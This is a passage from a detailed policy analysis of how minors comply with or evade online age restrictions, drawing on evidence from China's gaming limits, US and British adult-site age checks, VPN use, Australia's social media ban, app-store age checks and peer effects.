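Less time online did not clearly help students in other ways. The published study found no detectable short-run improvement in academic performance and no clear increase in study time. Wang also examined the scores of 19,203 students who took a practice college entrance exam in the city of Binzhou in January 2022. Using exact birthdates from the city's records, Wang tested whether scores began to slip once students turned 18 and could play freely. In some versions of the analysis they did, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on. Minors in the national survey also reported being less happy after the rule, relative to older students. This evidence is only suggestive, but being less happy would make the rule harder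 for them to accept.

### Borrowed identities

Wang found that under the restriction, minors' daily internet use fell by about 89 minutes relative to older students in households of four people or fewer, but showed no statistically significant change in larger households. One explanation is that children in larger households have more adults whose identities they can borrow. Another is that parents with fewer children supervise them more closely.

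Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, asked directly about borrowing. In December 2021, three months after the second rule began, they surveyed 430 young people who had played online games for at least two hours a day before it. About 14% said they used a family member's identity when the game locked them out, and 3% said they rented someone else's account. They count the remaining 84.7% as compliant.

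That is probably too high. The researchers recruited through teachers they knew, and pupils may not want to admit rule-breaking in a survey that came through school. A quarter of the sample also said they did not feel restricted, which is odd for people who had been playing for hours a day and could now legally play for only three hours a week. Wang cites reports from parents and students that about a third of minors use a parent's account.

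Many minors evidently kept playing heavily under the 2019 rule. Before September 2021, the legal limit on most days was 90 minutes, yet the young people in the same sample played for an average of three and a half hours a day. They are a selected group, but not a rare exception. Chinese state media reported in 2021 that 13.2% of minors who played online games did so for more than two hours on weekdays, according to Fortune.

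China's 2019 rule may still have had some effect. *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (Barwick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used phone records from students at a Chinese university, most of whom were too old for the rule to cover. Students with more friends under 18 cut their app use more when it took effect, which suggests that the rule changed what those friends were doing.

In a small study of the 2021 rule, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) followed 459 rural teenagers, a group that Zhou and colleagues found more likely to break the rule. Over a year, weekly time on phone games fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among the third whose questionnaire scores suggested smartphone addiction, and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the rest. The study had no unrestricted comparison group, and people selected for extreme scores tend to move back towards the average anyway. But the direction of the change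 agrees with Wang's survey results.

### Where the money went

Wang's *Restricting Minors’ Online Gaming* looks for the same effect in the app market, using estimates of daily revenue for 791 high-earning iPhone apps in China from May 2021 to March 2022. Wang reasons that an app earns roughly in proportion to its active users, so falling revenue suggests falling use. Wang compares games with all other apps, and compares types of leisure app, such as books and social media, with non-recreational apps.

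| Type of app | Approximate change in revenue after the 2021 rule | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Games rated 4+ | +9% | No |
| Games rated 9+ | −12% | Yes |
| Games rated 12+ | −3% | No |
| Games rated 17+ | +8% | Unclear |
| Books | +23% | Yes |
| Social media | +11% | No |
| Entertainment | +9% | No |
| Education | −17% | Yes |

The text calls the rise for games rated 17+ insignificant, but the standard error in the paper's own table puts it on the borderline.

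The fall in revenue from games rated 9+ is consistent with minors playing less, and the rise in revenue from book apps is consistent with some of them reading instead. But the data don't show who was spending. Apple's ratings describe a game's content, so adults may provide most of the revenue of a game rated 9+. Qimai, a commercial analytics company, estimates the revenue partly from app store rankings. Its figures leave out Android phones, which had nearly four-fifths of the Chinese market.

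Wang's comparison with other apps may also exaggerate how much games lost, because the rule would have helped those other apps if some players moved from games to book apps. The fall in education apps could be due to the government's crackdown on private tutoring companies, which began in July 2021, rather than to any change in children's leisure.

According to the abstract, use of social media went up, but the study measured revenue rather than use, and the increase could be due to chance. In the family survey, Wang found no sign that minors had moved to short videos more than older students had. The evidence that the rule pushed children towards other apps is therefore fairly good for books and weak for everything else.

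### Why the results differ

Most of the apparent conflict between Zendle and colleagues' study and Wang's comes from differences in their data. The Unity study measures player accounts of all ages in one part of the games market. Minors are a small minority there, so they could easily have cut their gaming by a third without noticeably changing Unity's totals. The family survey relies on teenagers' own reports of all their time online. Unity's data doesn't distinguish children from adults, and survey respondents can misremember or lie.

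It is harder to say how much of the fall in minors' gaming came from the identity checks, because no study separates their effect from that of the other changes made at the time. On 1 September 2021 the Chinese government cut minors' legal hours by more than two-thirds, connected all games to the national identity-verification system and ended guest play. These changes came during what Letzing (2021) describes as a broader effort to enforce social guidelines.

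The best clue is Wang's report in the app study that game revenue fell substantially on weekdays, when minors may not play at all, but fell less or even rose on weekends. Official disapproval of gaming should have affected weekdays and weekends about equally. Locking minors out on weekdays would produce this pattern, but so would families choosing to follow the timetable. The paper doesn't print the estimates behind the claim, so it is weak evidence.

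Other findings suggest that checks were not enough without adult supervision. The share playing any online games fell 11 percentage points among high school students, who have teachers and parents watching them. When Wang adds 16- to 19-year-olds who are not in high school, the fall shrinks to 3 points and is no longer statistically significant, even though the same login system applies to every 17-year-old in China. In boarding schools, daily gaming fell even among 18-year-olds, whom the rule doesn't cover, perhaps because they lost the friends they played with or because the schools became stricter with everyone.

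State pressure probably had most of its effect through the companies. A firm that needs a licence for its next game has a strong reason to check identities properly, which would explain why the large companies said they complied, while Zendle and colleagues doubt that thousands of small ones could. There is much less evidence that pressure changed what children or parents wanted. Although the government's disapproval was clear, many Chinese parents seem to have let a child use their account, as some parents did in Australia.

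The Chinese evidence supports part of the Australian regulator's explanation. Real identity checks that companies are afraid to skip seem to have reduced minors' gaming. But perhaps a fifth of high school minors still played every day, because the system checks that an identity belongs to an adult, not that the adult is the one playing. Some companies added face recognition to catch this, but relatives can get a child past that too. If Australian platforms adopted checks this strict, false birthdates would largely stop working, and borrowed adult accounts would probably become the main form of evasion.

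Game companies could settle much of this, because they hold records of playing times linked to verified ages, but they have not given independent researchers access. Tencent does publish minors' share of the playing time on its games, which was lower in September 2021 than a year earlier. But that share falls by the same amount whether children stop playing or continue under a parent's name, so it cannot show how many complied.

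## Whether blocked users stop, switch or find a way round

Suppose an age check stops a 15-year-old from opening an app. She might give it up, switch to another product that meets the same want, or get round the block. Giving up and switching count the same in the compliance formula, because either way she has stopped using the restricted product. Her parents might see a difference, especially if she has switched to an app with weaker moderation.

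People disagree about which response is most common. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, concludes in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that good checks deter many children. Many opponents of Britain's age-check law expected VPNs to make it pointless. The most detailed data come from American adult websites, where more activity continued on sites that ignored age-check laws than through VPNs.

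### How researchers measure each response

No single source of data captures all three responses, and each has a characteristic error.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search data | How often people in a place look for a site or a VPN | Relative figures only, and searches made through a VPN count towards another place |
| VPN downloads | Installations of VPN apps | No information on who downloaded the app, why, or whether they used it |
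| Daily VPN users | Estimates of how many people open a VPN app each day | Modelled from partial data, with no ages or reasons |
| Website traffic | Visits to a site from a given country | VPN users can drop out, and one person can count several times |
| Surveys | What people say they did and why | Poor memory, reluctance to admit rule-breaking |
| Tracked devices | Sites that volunteers actually visited | Small or unusual samples, and private browsing may not show up |

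VPNs cause the most trouble for measurement because they make traffic data overstate how many people stop. VPN downloads overstate evasion when commentators use them to measure it, because a download doesn't show whether the person was 14 or 44, or whether they wanted to avoid an age check, watch foreign television or use public wifi safely.

### Adult sites in American states

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring adult websites to check that visitors were at least 18, and 24 other states have since passed similar laws. Sites typically have to ask for a government identity document or payment card details, rather than just have visitors tick a box. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, describe how the biggest sites responded. Pornhub, the largest, blocked everyone in most of these states, including adults. The next two largest carried on without checks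 through the end of 2024, counting on how hard it is for an American state to sue a company based in the Czech Republic.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state over time. They pre-registered the study by publishing their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose whichever method gives the most striking result. To estimate what would have happened without an age-verification law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without such laws whose earlier searches had followed a similar path. The results held up when they repeated the analysis under many reasonable choices of method.

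Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site were 51% lower than the synthetic control. Searches for the largest non-complying site were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPN services were 23.6% higher. The team concludes that overall consumption probably fell but that many users moved to sites without checks.

These percentages can't be combined to show how many people stopped, switched or found a way round, because each measures a change from a different starting level and Google Trends doesn't publish the number of searches. People need to search for a VPN only once, so a modest rise in searches could accompany a large rise in use. Someone in Louisiana who searches for Pornhub with a VPN running may be counted in another state, so part of the 51% fall could come from people who never stopped searching for it.

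Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by using browsing records from about 550,000 American desktop and mobile users. Comscore, a market research company, recorded which sites each device visited and for how long, and it knew where each panel member lived even if their connection showed a different location. If a device in a state where Pornhub was blocked still spent time on the site, its owner had probably used a VPN. The researchers used a difference-in-differences comparison with states that had no block to estimate what happened to every 100 hours that people had been spending on the 25 largest adult sites.

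| What happened to the time | Hours | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 | Unchecked use |
| Continued on restricted sites through a VPN | 30 | Evasion |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 | Substitution |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 | Stopped |

The total time people spent on adult sites therefore fell by only about 10%. On the sites that restricted access it fell by 40%, from 50 hours to 30, a smaller drop than the 51% fall in searches. Searches made through VPNs may explain part of that gap, although time and searches are different measures. The team found no meaningful move to obscure sites outside the top 25, which is evidence against the fear that these laws push people towards the fringes of the web.

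By a rough estimate from the table, even perfect enforcement against websites might leave well over half of the activity in place. If every site had shut out these users, and people on the unrestricted sites had behaved like the rest, at least 60 of the 100 hours would have continued through VPNs. More would have continued if any of the people who had switched sites had got a VPN instead of giving up.

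That estimate applies to adults, because the Comscore panel contains no minors. The team argues that the behaviour of 18- to 24-year-olds is a useful guide to that of teenagers. Pornhub's block makes the comparison easier, because it gave adults no way to prove their age and so left them in the same position as a 16-year-old. Where a site checks ages instead of leaving the state, adults can pass the check, and the children still blocked may be more or less determined than adults to find a way round.

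The panel also underrepresents phones, which most people use to watch pornography, because 87% of its devices are desktop computers. It misses private browsing too, which could be a large share of the total. In Britain, 78% of regular users told Ofcom that they visited adult sites in private mode at least some of the time. Private browsing doesn't get anyone past a block, but people who care enough about privacy to use it may also be more likely to have a VPN.

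Most adult sites still don't check users' ages in states that require them to. Researchers at Georgia Tech found software from age-check companies on more than 1,500 websites in Georgia and Texas, but judged compliance among adult sites to be low. Their automated method may have missed checks that appear only when a user logs in.

### Britain since July 2025

Britain's law has the same purpose, but most of the largest sites there stayed and checked users' ages. Since 25 July 2025, any service that allows pornography has had to use what Ofcom calls "highly effective" age assurance, such as facial age estimation or a match with photo ID. A sample of 32 services completed more than 69 million checks in the second half of the year, 23 times as many as in the first half.

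The ten most popular pornography sites all now check ages. By June 2026, 64 of the top 100 did so, another ten had blocked British users, and the other 26 did neither. But the top 100 attract a little over a fifth of British visits to adult sites, and the rest go to thousands of smaller ones. A quarter or fewer of the sites with little traffic had checks, compared with about nine in ten of the busiest.

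Ofcom estimates that daily visits to some 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third after age checks began. Its data come from Similarweb, an analytics company, which counts people who switch on a VPN during a visit but not those already connected to one, so part of the fall comes from people who are still visiting. Another part comes from adults who would rather not prove their age. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they had cut down since the checks began. The traffic data can't separate adults from children, so they don't show how far the law achieved its main aim.

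Ofcom also compared 41 sites that introduced checks at the start with 17 that never did. Visits to the sites with checks fell sharply, while visits to the others stayed broadly stable overall. Ten of the 17 unchecked sites gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. These gains look small next to the losses at the sites with checks, so switching probably explains only part of the fall, though the comparison covers a tiny share of the market.

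This discourages site owners from adding checks. A check costs a median of only about six pence per user, but a site that introduces one may lose much of its audience to a rival that hasn't. The number of top-100 sites with checks had been falling since January 2026 because unchecked sites were becoming more popular. Ofcom has fined seven companies, and the largest fine was £1.35 million. It says that 73% of the 88 services it has investigated have added checks or blocked British users.

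The best evidence about children comes from software that Ofcom installed, with agreement, on the devices of 8- to 14-year-olds. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 8% of them visited a pornography site in a given month. Half of these children went only to sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left. The other half reached at least one site without checks. Five of the children who visited pornography sites had also done so in an earlier round, before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old who had used only Pornhub later visited 25 other sites.

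Five children are too few to generalise from, but the pattern fits what teenagers say in surveys. In BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 British 11- to 17-year-olds for the government, 37% said they had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check. In answer to a separate question, 34% said they had chosen one because they knew its check would be easy to get round. Most were looking for games, chat apps or shops rather than adult content. The questions covered whether they had ever done this, so some of these choices predate the law.

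Teenagers may have kept using dating apps after the duties began because the apps have no easy substitute. In December 2025, five months after the start, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May. A pornography site that doesn't check ages offers much the same thing as one that does, but an unpopular dating app has few people to meet. The age checks on dating apps were also weak, since two of the four services Ofcom examined did not test whether the face in front of the camera was live. The December sample included only 118 teenagers, so the survey could have missed a fall of several percentage points.

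### How many people turned to VPNs

VPN apps rose sharply in the British download charts as soon as the checks began, and Ofcom has since published two quite different accounts of what happened next.

| Data supplier | Daily users before the checks | Peak, August 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia | About 650,000 | 1.4–1.5 million | About 900,000 by November 2025 |
| Similarweb | 1.2 million | No figure given | 2.2 million (data to May 2026) |

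In Apptopia figures reported in The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* (2025), a spike in VPN use appeared to have largely passed by the autumn. After changing its data supplier, Ofcom concluded that use had stayed high. VPN use ended about 40% above its starting level in the older series and more than 80% above in the newer one.

Neither company counts VPN users directly. An Ofcom spokesperson told ISPreview, a British site about internet providers, that the supplier trains models on several sources of data and produces totals for each app. Similarweb's figures cover only mobile apps, so they leave out VPNs on laptops. The two suppliers' starting levels differ by almost a factor of two, which is more than the rise either reports after the spike. VPN use rose and some of the rise lasted, but its size is uncertain.

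Download counts are even less useful. Compare the Cloud's *UK age verification law drove VPN downloads above 800,000 a month* reports the news site Cybernews's counts of more than two million downloads in August 2025 and nearly 800,000 a month by April 2026. At 800,000 a month, downloads over the eight months after August would have totalled more than six million, but the highest estimate of the rise in daily users is one million. Many people must have installed a VPN and barely used it, downloaded several, or replaced one with another.

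Surveys are the only evidence on how much of the rise comes from children. BMG found in May 2026 that 22% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the past three months. The most common reason, given by 30% of those who had ever used one, was to keep their activity private. About 7% of all children said they used a VPN to reach age-restricted services. In answer to another question, 10% said they had got past an age check by changing their apparent location. In a separate Ofcom survey, 5% said they had used a VPN to reach content or features meant for older people.

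Britain has roughly five and a half million people aged 11 to 17, so if 10% of them use VPNs, that is about 550,000 children. Only a third of child VPN users use one daily or almost daily, which leaves perhaps 190,000 on a typical day, less than a fifth of the extra million users in the Similarweb series. Children may under-report their VPN use, but they would have to do so on a very large scale to account for most of the rise. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, Victoria Baines, a former Facebook safety executive, also cites research by a British online-safety charity that did not attribute the growth to children.

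Most of the new VPN users are therefore probably adults, whom the age limit was not meant to keep out. Their use of VPNs shows how much people dislike proving their age to a pornography site, which is a drawback of the law, but it is poor evidence that the law fails to stop children.

Ofcom's July report puts the share of 16- and 17-year-olds who have ever used a VPN at 77%, against 31% in BMG's survey. Ofcom's figure is much higher because it comes from the research behind its *Proving age to access online pornography* (2026), which included only people who said they had visited pornography sites.

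Britain's House of Lords nonetheless voted in January 2026 to bar VPN companies from serving under-18s, and the government consulted on ways to limit children's use of VPNs. When the government announced a social media ban for under-16s in June, it put the duty on platforms to take "robust steps" to detect and prevent attempts to get round age checks, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site.

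An age limit on VPNs would need its own age checks, and parents could easily get round it. BMG found that 43% of children who currently use a VPN have a parent who pays for it. The limit would also affect many children who use a VPN for something else, 81% of whom say it makes them feel safer. Platforms can often recognise a VPN connection, but they can't tell from this whether the user is a British 14-year-old or a Dutch adult.

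### Where Australian children went

Few Australian children had needed a VPN to stay on social media, so the Australian evidence is more useful on whether blocked users switch to other activities. The eSafety Commissioner's survey also asked its 803 children about their other online activities, before the age limit and three months afterwards.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
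| Played online video games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Used Pinterest in the past four weeks | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used Reddit in the past four weeks | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Used BeReal in the past four weeks | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The survey found no statistically significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. Some critics of the ban had feared that lonely teenagers would turn to these tools. However, a survey of frequency alone could miss a change in what children use them for.

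*Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from the evaluation's academic partner, the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes these figures as early signs of "redistribution rather than disengagement". The eSafety Commissioner, however, says it is unclear whether the law caused the changes or they are ordinary fluctuation.

The caution seems right, particularly about messaging. If the law had driven children from Snapchat to WhatsApp, the rise in messaging should roughly match the fall in social media use. But Snapchat use fell by under four percentage points, while daily messaging rose by almost 12, and the share of children using social media at least daily stayed at about three in five. Boys reported using social media less, but the rise in messaging was statistically significant only among girls, who used social media as often as before. This suggests that children added WhatsApp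 to their existing apps rather than switching to it.

The timing of the surveys is another possible explanation. The first took place in November and December, near the end of the Australian school year, and the second in March and April, early in the next. By then some of the children had started secondary school, which is a common time to get a first phone and join new group chats. Without a comparison group, the surveys can't show how much messaging normally grows over those months.

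Reddit is restricted, but the share of children using it rose by half. The share with an account stayed at 3.6%, which means that the new users were reading without logging in, as the law allows. Pinterest, which is not restricted, also gained users. Some of them plausibly switched from Instagram, because Pinterest's pictures resemble part of what Instagram offers. Each increase amounts to a few dozen children in the sample.

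Some use may also have moved out of parents' sight. Among parents whose child had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Children may have become more secretive, or parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with the problem and stopped asking.

### What an app store can block

When users can move freely between services, a regulator has a reason to restrict access at a point all users must pass through. On phones, that point is the app store. Apple and Google run nearly all app stores, so a government can deal with two companies instead of thousands.

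An app store can block new downloads and updates, but it normally doesn't remove apps already on people's phones, and it has no control over websites. The country setting on a user's account determines which store they see, so someone with an account registered abroad can often still download an app that is missing at home. Android phones can install apps from outside Google's store, while Apple allows this only in a few places, mainly the European Union.

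The removal of TikTok in the United States showed how much these limits matter in the short run. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores. Stores that kept offering the app faced fines of $5,000 for each user they served. On the night of 18 January 2025, Apple and Google removed TikTok, and the company shut down its American service. It restored the service the next day, after the incoming president, Donald Trump, promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google returned the app to their stores on 13 February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they wouldn't be punished.

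For almost four weeks, people in the United States could use TikTok but not download it from the main stores. The company said it had 170 million American users, and most of them could keep using the app by leaving it on their phones. The removal affected people who had deleted it, bought a new phone or never had it. A longer removal would have had more effect, because people replace phones and an app without updates slowly stops working properly. Some users had switched to other apps before the deadline, and in the preceding week RedNote, a Chinese rival, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

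India went much further. On 29 June 2020, during a border conflict with China, its government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. App stores removed TikTok, internet providers blocked it, and the company itself stopped serving its roughly 200 million Indian users, so even installed copies stopped working. People could still watch short videos, because Instagram introduced Reels in India within about a week and YouTube launched Shorts there in September. Both companies evidently expected many of TikTok's users to switch. The ban removed TikTok from the market, as the government wanted, but it would have been a poor way to reduce the time people spent on short videos.

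Governments also use app stores to remove tools for getting round other blocks. In 2017 Apple removed VPN apps that lacked a government licence from its Chinese store, and later told two American senators that it had removed 674 of them that year. In July 2024 it removed about 25 VPN apps from its Russian store because the communications regulator demanded it.

Removing an app from app stores probably hurts a VPN more than a social network. Censors keep finding and blocking the servers that VPNs use, so a VPN that can't update may stop working within months, while an old copy of TikTok still plays videos. Timing also matters. Millions of people in China learned to use a VPN just after the government suddenly blocked Instagram, which would have been much harder if app stores had already removed VPNs. People who installed a VPN earlier can keep using it for a while, so removal mainly affects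 those who have not yet thought about evading restrictions.

### Why platforms and stores each want the other to check

Several American states now want app stores to check ages as well as remove apps. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. The Texas law requires a store to verify the age of everyone who opens an account, link each minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent for every download or purchase. The store must also tell app developers which age band a user is in. California's law is milder and is due to start in 2027. Whoever sets up a device enters the user's age, and the device passes on an age band without verifying it.

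The Texas law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025 a federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked it in cases brought by a technology trade association and a group of students. He found that it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech, and compared it to making bookshops check the age of every customer at the door. Texas appealed. Six months before Pitman's ruling, the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. The two rulings are compatible because states may keep sexual material from minors, but a check at the app store is on weaker legal ground because it also covers newspapers, Bibles and weather forecasts.

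Meta wants app stores to check ages, as its use of Apple's age signal in Australia suggests. It argues that families should have to prove a child's age only once. The British traffic figures suggest a commercial reason. A platform that introduces a strict check on its own annoys its adult users and may lose them to a rival. If the store does the check, every platform's users go through it, and no platform can attract users by being less strict. The store would also take much of the blame for mistakes.

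Apple and Google object that the duty would make them collect sensitive information from everyone, including people who only want a calculator app, and pass age data to developers who don't need it. They also argue that the platforms know far more about what users do inside their apps. Apple and Google too have a commercial interest, since the duty would expose them to legal risk and make apps harder to buy.

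An app store can check a user's age once for every app, but that check won't detect a 13-year-old using her mother's phone. A platform can detect that someone on an adult's account talks like a 13-year-old, but only after she has used it for some time. A rule that made only one of them responsible would miss some children whom the other is better placed to identify.

A larger gap is that app-store checks don't cover the web. Apple doesn't allow pornography apps in its store, so a check there wouldn't affect the sites that most age-check laws target, and a teenager who can't download Instagram can open it in a browser. EPPC (2025), a conservative think tank in Washington, proposes closing this gap by having the device tell each website only whether the user is an adult. It calculates that Apple and Google account for 99% of mobile devices and, with Microsoft, 89% of browsers.

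Such a signal would make it harder to avoid checks by switching sites, but only if the new site asked for the signal and acted on it. The American sites that ignored the age laws could ignore this too, unless the browser refused to open them. A child using an adult's device would still count as an adult. A device-level system would also give three companies control over which websites people can visit. Governments could later use that control for other purposes, as China and Russia have done with Apple's App Store.

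Ofcom has not yet taken a position on store-level checks and will publish a report on app stores by January 2027. It is also looking at search engines. In its tests of general pornography searches, a third of first-page results on Google and more than half on Bing led to sites with neither an age check nor a block on British visitors. Google and Microsoft have agreed to work on making such sites harder to find. That would add some friction without requiring anyone to prove their age. It would also reach children who switch to unchecked sites, which better checks on the big sites can't do.

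## Do peers cause noncompliance or only accompany it?

Banned Australian teenagers whose friends are still on social media are far more likely to be there themselves. This could be because friends keep each other online, or only because friends tend to be alike. If friends do keep each other online, a regulator who closes one account also makes the platform less attractive to several other people. Otherwise, the regulator has to deal with each child separately.

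In their spring survey, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 14- and 15-year-olds how many of their five closest friends they thought were using a restricted platform. Among those who answered above the median, 80.9% had used one in the past week, compared with 36.5% of the others. The correlation was 0.50, which is strong for survey data on behaviour.

| Close friends thought to be using | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
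|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager's own past-week use | 15% | 40% | 18% | 65% | 71% | 86% |

The team describes the rise as smooth, but use drops from 40% to 18% between one friend and two. The drop is probably noise, because the four lowest groups together include fewer than 100 teenagers, by a rough estimate from the averages. Each group's percentage may therefore have a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

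### Four explanations for the correlation

Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one moment can't show why people tend to break restrictions when their peers do. The explanation that fits their theory is peer influence, in which a girl keeps Snapchat because her friends are on it. But influence runs in both directions, so she may have drawn her friends back.

Friends also resemble each other before any rule exists, because teenagers who love posting videos tend to befriend others who do. Sociologists call this homophily, and an invented example shows how large a gap it can produce without any peer influence. Suppose half of all teenagers are keen on social media and half are lukewarm, and 90% of the keen ones and 40% of the lukewarm ones still use it. Each teenager's five closest friends share their type. About 86% of teenagers with four or five friends online would then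 be users, compared with about 44% of the rest. That gap is almost as large as the one in the survey.

Teenagers may also not know what their friends do, and may guess from their own behaviour. The team asked respondents what they thought their friends used, and didn't ask the friends. Other answers hint at this kind of guessing. Banned teenagers estimated on average that 30% of people their age had quit, but those who had quit themselves estimated 45%. Everyone was estimating the same number, so the gap shows that teenagers' estimates of what others do depend on their own situation. It doesn't prove that they guess from their own behaviour, because quitters may know more quitters.

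Finally, friends may all stay online because of a shared cause outside the friendship. If a platform hasn't checked anyone's age in a class, a group of friends can all keep using it without influencing one another. Age is another shared cause, since friends are usually about the same age and use was higher at 15 than at 14. That difference was only 11 points, so it can't explain most of a 44-point gap. The survey question also didn't limit the five friends to under-16s, so a 15-year-old with older friends would have counted some who were using the platforms legally.

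The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a platform closes the friends' accounts and leaves the girl's open. If her friends influence her, she should use the platform less. If any of the other three is the full explanation, her use should stay the same.

### The June follow-up

According to the Max Planck Society, the June 2026 survey covered 792 teenagers, 423 of whom had also taken part in April. It found that use among 14- and 15-year-olds had risen from 64% to 92% and compliance had fallen to about 6%. Compliance also fell among the 93 teenagers whom the team could compare across both surveys, presumably the 14- and 15-year-olds among the 423, so the fall can't be due only to different people answering.

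Half of the teenagers said they had left at least one restricted platform and then returned. This is consistent with April's 27%, because someone who gave up Instagram but kept TikTok had left a platform without complying. Sixty-three percent said more of their friends were using social media than a month earlier.

Bursztyn and colleagues correctly predicted in April that compliance would fall. They deserve credit for this, because a rise was also plausible while platforms were still removing accounts and the regulator was pressing them to do more. In their revised abstract, they call the fall "consistent with this mechanism", meaning the social disadvantage of leaving while peers stay. That is fair, but several other mechanisms would produce the same fall.

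The simplest explanation is that each teenager returned independently. A boy who lost his account in December might have taken a few months to open another, or been nervous until he saw that nobody got into trouble. The teenagers' reports about their friends don't rule this out, because most people will notice more friends using if use rises for any reason. The Max Planck Society says that teenagers came back once they realised most others were carrying on. That is closer to direct evidence, but it depends on teenagers knowing their own motives, and "everyone else was on it" is an easy reason for a 15-year-old to give.

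The rise may also have been smaller than it looks. April's 64% was low, since other estimates of use from about the same time ranged from about three-quarters to more than 85%. If the true rate in April was 80%, use rose by 12 points rather than 28, and much of the apparent collapse in compliance came from an error in the first measurement. However, the 93 repeat respondents did change their answers, which is evidence against this explanation.

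The direction of the fall supports the model better than its size does, because the team's predicted level changed as more answers came in, which makes that prediction hard to prove wrong. With compliance already at 6%, further surveys also can't easily distinguish a stable low level from a slide to zero.

### What children thought everyone else was doing

The regulator's survey provides a different test, because it measured children's beliefs about their peers before and after the age limit. If those beliefs drive use, use should change when they change.

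| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children: "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children: kids without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents: accounts are common in my child's peer group | 73.4% | 60.0% |
| Parents: I feel pressure to conform to what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents: I worry my child will be left out | 27.7% | 28.4% |

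All of these changes are statistically significant except the last. Beliefs about peers fell by 11 points, while the share of children who had used a restricted platform fell by only about four. So children came to see social media as less universal, but most kept using it.

This counts against a simple peer explanation, in which every drop in perceived use produces a matching drop in actual use, but not against the threshold model. If most teenagers will leave social media only once two-thirds of their peers do, a fall from 85% to 74% in the share who think most children use it is far too small to matter.

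Children may also have understood the statement differently from the researchers. More than four in five children had used a restricted platform, so by that measure anyone who stopped agreeing with the statement became less accurate. But if "use social media" means having an account, the children were about right, because the share with an account fell by about ten points, from a small majority to a minority.

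The eSafety Commissioner warns that the change in beliefs may not come from seeing friends lose accounts. Schools, parents and the news were all discussing the law, and that alone could make social media seem less normal. One child aged 13 to 15 reported feeling less left out because more friends were off social media. But parents' worry that their own child would be excluded, the fear most closely tied to network effects, didn't change.

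The regulator asked these questions in March and April, before the fall in compliance that Bursztyn and colleagues found. If friends were returning in large numbers, the share of children who think most people their age use social media should have risen back towards 85% by the regulator's six-month survey in June and July.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Unlike these surveys, experiments can change what friends do while holding everything else fixed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They would later draw a price at random, and a student would get an offer only if her stated minimum was no higher than that price. She had no reason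 to exaggerate, because too high a figure could lose her an offer she would have liked.

They then asked the same students how much money they would need to deactivate if the researchers were also offering money to everyone else taking part at their university. Last, they asked about deactivating all participants' accounts together, including the student's own, and let students give up money to make it happen. These are the averages for current users.

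| Choice | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leave while others get an offer to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Have all participants leave at once | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first two rows are good evidence that peers matter. The student and the app are the same in both, and only the expected behaviour of other students differs. The average price fell by 29% for TikTok and 21% for Instagram, and neither similarity between friends nor a missing age check can explain the drop. The share of users who would leave without payment rose from 8% to 28% for TikTok and from 14% to 31% for Instagram.

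The effect is moderate, though. About seven in ten users still wanted money to leave when their fellow students had an offer too. This probably understates the effect of other students actually leaving, because participants knew only that others would get an offer, not that they would accept it. The plan also depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of it going ahead at about 45% on average.

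The third row measures whether students want the platform to disappear, while the second measures whether they would leave it once others had begun to. A student can be willing to pay to have everyone off TikTok and still want $39 to leave first, or even to leave along with others. A teenager may therefore sincerely support a ban and still break it. Support for the law is a poor guide to compliance when people expect others to stay.

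The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, which people don't use to keep up with friends. Students still valued having those apps around, so they weren't simply hostile to phones or technology companies. But some of the other answers were inconsistent. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% were willing to pay for everyone to leave. Only about half of the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually ready to quit. All were adults choosing whether to leave for four weeks, with no law requiring it.

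### Random roommates

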